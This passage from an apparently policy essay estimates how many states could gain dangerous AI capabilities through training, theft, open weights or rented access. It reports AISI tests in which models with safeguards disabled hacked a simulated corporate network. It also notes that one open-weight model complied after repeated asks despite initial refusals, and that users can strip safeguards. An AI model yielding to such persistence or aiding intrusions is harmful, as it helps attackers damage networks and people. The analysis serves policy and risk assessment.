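| 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | $23 million | 1.8 years | 10–11 months |
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | $13.5 million | 1.6 years | 9 months |
| 3.8-fold | 1.4-fold | $6.6 million | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| 3-fold | none | $37 million | 2.1 years | 12 months |

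Older evidence is consistent with these rates. Pilz and colleagues note that the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold each year.

Recent models sometimes show much larger reductions in compute. In Epoch AI's data comparing open and closed models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. At a threefold yearly rate, six months of better methods would explain less than a twofold reduction. Distillation and a more efficient design could account for some of the rest, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Either way, a follower can use much less compute than the leader did without waiting years.

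The real cost is higher than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, developers also have to pay for experiments. If the final run takes 12% to 23% of the research compute, as it did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole project behind the $13.5 million run would cost $60 million to $110 million. Second, chips may not get cheaper to rent while demand for them is high. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

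At $2 an hour for an H100, that project would occupy about 3,400 to 6,300 H100s for a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that countries other than the United States and China had around 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Those chips are not spread evenly, but ten or twenty countries could plausibly collect 6,300, though that number of countries is a guess. With that many chips, they could reach a threshold by about 2029 that costs $1 billion to reach now.

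The same state would fall further behind the frontier every year. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute triples every year and Anthropic's quadruples. Suppose the leader's biggest run starts at $1 billion and triples in cost every year, while the state always spends $100 million. In three years, the state would go from spending a tenth as much as the leader to spending less than half a percent as much. But it would pass the leader's original capability level after 1.6 years.

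By the same calculation, limits on chips that cut a state's compute to a tenth would delay it by about a year and a half to two years, and a cut to a hundredth would delay it by three to four years. Other governments can use that time to prepare, but keeping the state below a fixed level of capability for good would mean reducing its compute every year.

Some dangerous systems take too little compute to train for such limits to matter. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Eight H100s could train it in less than a day. They worry that similar specialised programs could help somebody design biological weapons. For those programs, good data and skilled biologists are scarcer than chips, so a count of capable states based on talent would be more accurate.

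### Counting models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules above 10²⁵ operations, and an American export rule from the Biden administration used 10²⁶. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023.

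| | Models by end of 2026 | Models by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a tenth of the largest run, released that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The number of models near the frontier stays at about 15 a year because the frontier moves, while the number above a fixed amount of compute grows faster every year. Kumar and Manning tested their method by retrospectively forecasting 2020 to 2023, and the true numbers all fell within their ranges. Their database of notable models misses many smaller ones, so their central estimates are probably too low.

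These are counts of models, not states. If the United States and China keep nearly all the compute for frontier models, most of the 165 models will come from those two countries, and several from the same company. The number of countries with at least one such model could easily stay below ten.

A fixed amount of compute is also a poor measure of danger, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with less than 2 × 10²⁴ operations at the end of 2028 could match one that took 10²⁶ in April 2025, when Kumar and Manning published their forecast. The later model would fall below both legal thresholds. The main training run of Yandex's newest model took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a count based on these thresholds would leave out Russia's best-known technology company.

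### A threshold that models may have crossed

Hacking is the clearest case of a danger threshold because OpenAI has defined one. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal.

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of two models that OpenAI had given that rating. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Its earlier networks had a weak spot for models to find, but this one had none that AISI knew of. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed.

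| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before.

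The test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, progress was very fast. In April, it had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's older, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

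Training such a model may cost a billion dollars, but using it to attack one network costs $168. A state with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 such attempts. Training costs therefore limit who can develop these abilities but hardly limit who can use them.

### Routes to a dangerous model

A state does not have to train a model to get the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra. The numbers below are rough guesses about what states could do, regardless of what they would choose to do.

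| Route | Earliest date | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Train at or near the frontier | now, or within months for China | 2 |
| Train later on a much smaller budget | 2028–29 | 10–20 |
| Steal the trained model | now | 5–10 |
| Download a comparable open-weight model | spring 2027 or later | nearly all |
| Rent access to the model | now | nearly all, if they can get past the safeguards |

The guess for training on a small budget assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $1 billion to train, but OpenAI has not disclosed the cost. Adding the rows together would count some states more than once.

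### Open weights

Counting states is almost meaningless, because any state, company or criminal group can download open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares these models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about five months behind.

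If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between March and June 2027. It could well take longer. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the big gains that closed models have made since April 2026. The gap also looked wider on long attacks. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after 11 steps of the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview finished, and V4 Pro did worse.

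Sources also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing, though none of those cited here suggests a gap of years. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly between October 2025 and the spring of 2026. In August 2026, the semiconductor analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

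Running the models also takes little hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for tests, so the true lag may be somewhat longer. AISI estimated the cost of a long attack on a simulated network at $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Renting an H100 for about 36 minutes would also cost $1.19.

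Limits on chips can slow the training of open-weight models, but once a developer publishes a model, they affect only how many copies of it a state can run. That number still matters for large projects. A state with a few dozen chips could attack some networks but could not run the 10,000 simultaneous agents that OpenAI used for its work on Navier–Stokes. A developer cannot withdraw a published model, and users can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but it complied after a few more attempts.

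The main decision is therefore whether to publish a model's weights, and only a few companies face it. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers, so the Chinese government could do more than any chip policy to limit how many states have access, but only if it acts before the weights are released.

Both AISI and Pilz and colleagues describe the delay before dangerous abilities spread as time to prepare. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before others can exploit them. If they do this well, a model at today's threshold will be less dangerous when it becomes freely available. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in biology, where even a better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

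### Theft

A thief who steals a frontier model does not have to wait for building one to become cheap. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of which take four bits each, so it fills around 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable disk. American companies don't publish the size of their best models, but the disks needed for one ten times as large would still fit in a bag. A dozen or so H100s could hold a model the size of V4 Pro in memory, though running it for many users would take more.

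Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal a model. The list is probably shorter for a well-guarded model and includes the few states with the strongest intelligence services. These are not necessarily the states with the most chips or the best mathematicians, so counting either would miss some of them. Russia has an experienced intelligence service and very little compute, so theft is more valuable to it than to China.

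Livermore's experience suggests that a stolen model might be hard to use. Frank told officials that most technical people doubted that anyone could transfer the bomb on a few pieces of paper, because so much of the skill came from practice. The Soviet Union had the same problem with American software, which it copied easily but used badly. A stolen model would take less of this skill to use, because it runs on standard chips, people can give it instructions in ordinary language, and it can help its new owners set it up. But improving it would take researchers and experiment compute that the thief lacks, so the stolen copy would fall behind as newer models came out.

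Export controls on chips don't prevent a state from stealing model weights, and they may encourage theft by making the state's own models worse. Only security at the AI companies helps prevent theft, and a single failure is enough for a model to be stolen. After a theft, limits on chips would still restrict how widely the state could use the model, as they do with open-weight models.

### Rented access

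A state can rent either chips or a finished model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI also finds that a lot of AI compute is outside the top laboratories, although their share may grow a great deal within a few years. A state with money and no chips could therefore train a model in somebody else's data centre. Renting chips adds mainly rich countries with small industries to the count.

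Renting chips through the cloud also weakens export controls that cover only hardware shipments. A government can close this gap by requiring cloud companies to check who their large customers are. That is easier than tracking individual chips, because a cloud company is unlikely to miss a training run that uses thousands of chips for months, and it can shut the run down.

Renting a finished model is much cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that rate, the median attack on Zero Energy would cost less than $17 by late 2028.

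But the owner of a rented model can refuse service, unlike the owner of a downloaded one. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so its results do not describe what a paying customer could do. The number of states that could use this route therefore depends on how well the safeguards work.

Limits on a state's own chips have no effect on this route, because the model runs on the developer's chips. A government that wants to restrict it needs rules about customers, safeguards and reporting for a few companies, most of them American. Even a careful developer would miss some attacks, because a $168 attack on one network looks much like ordinary security work.
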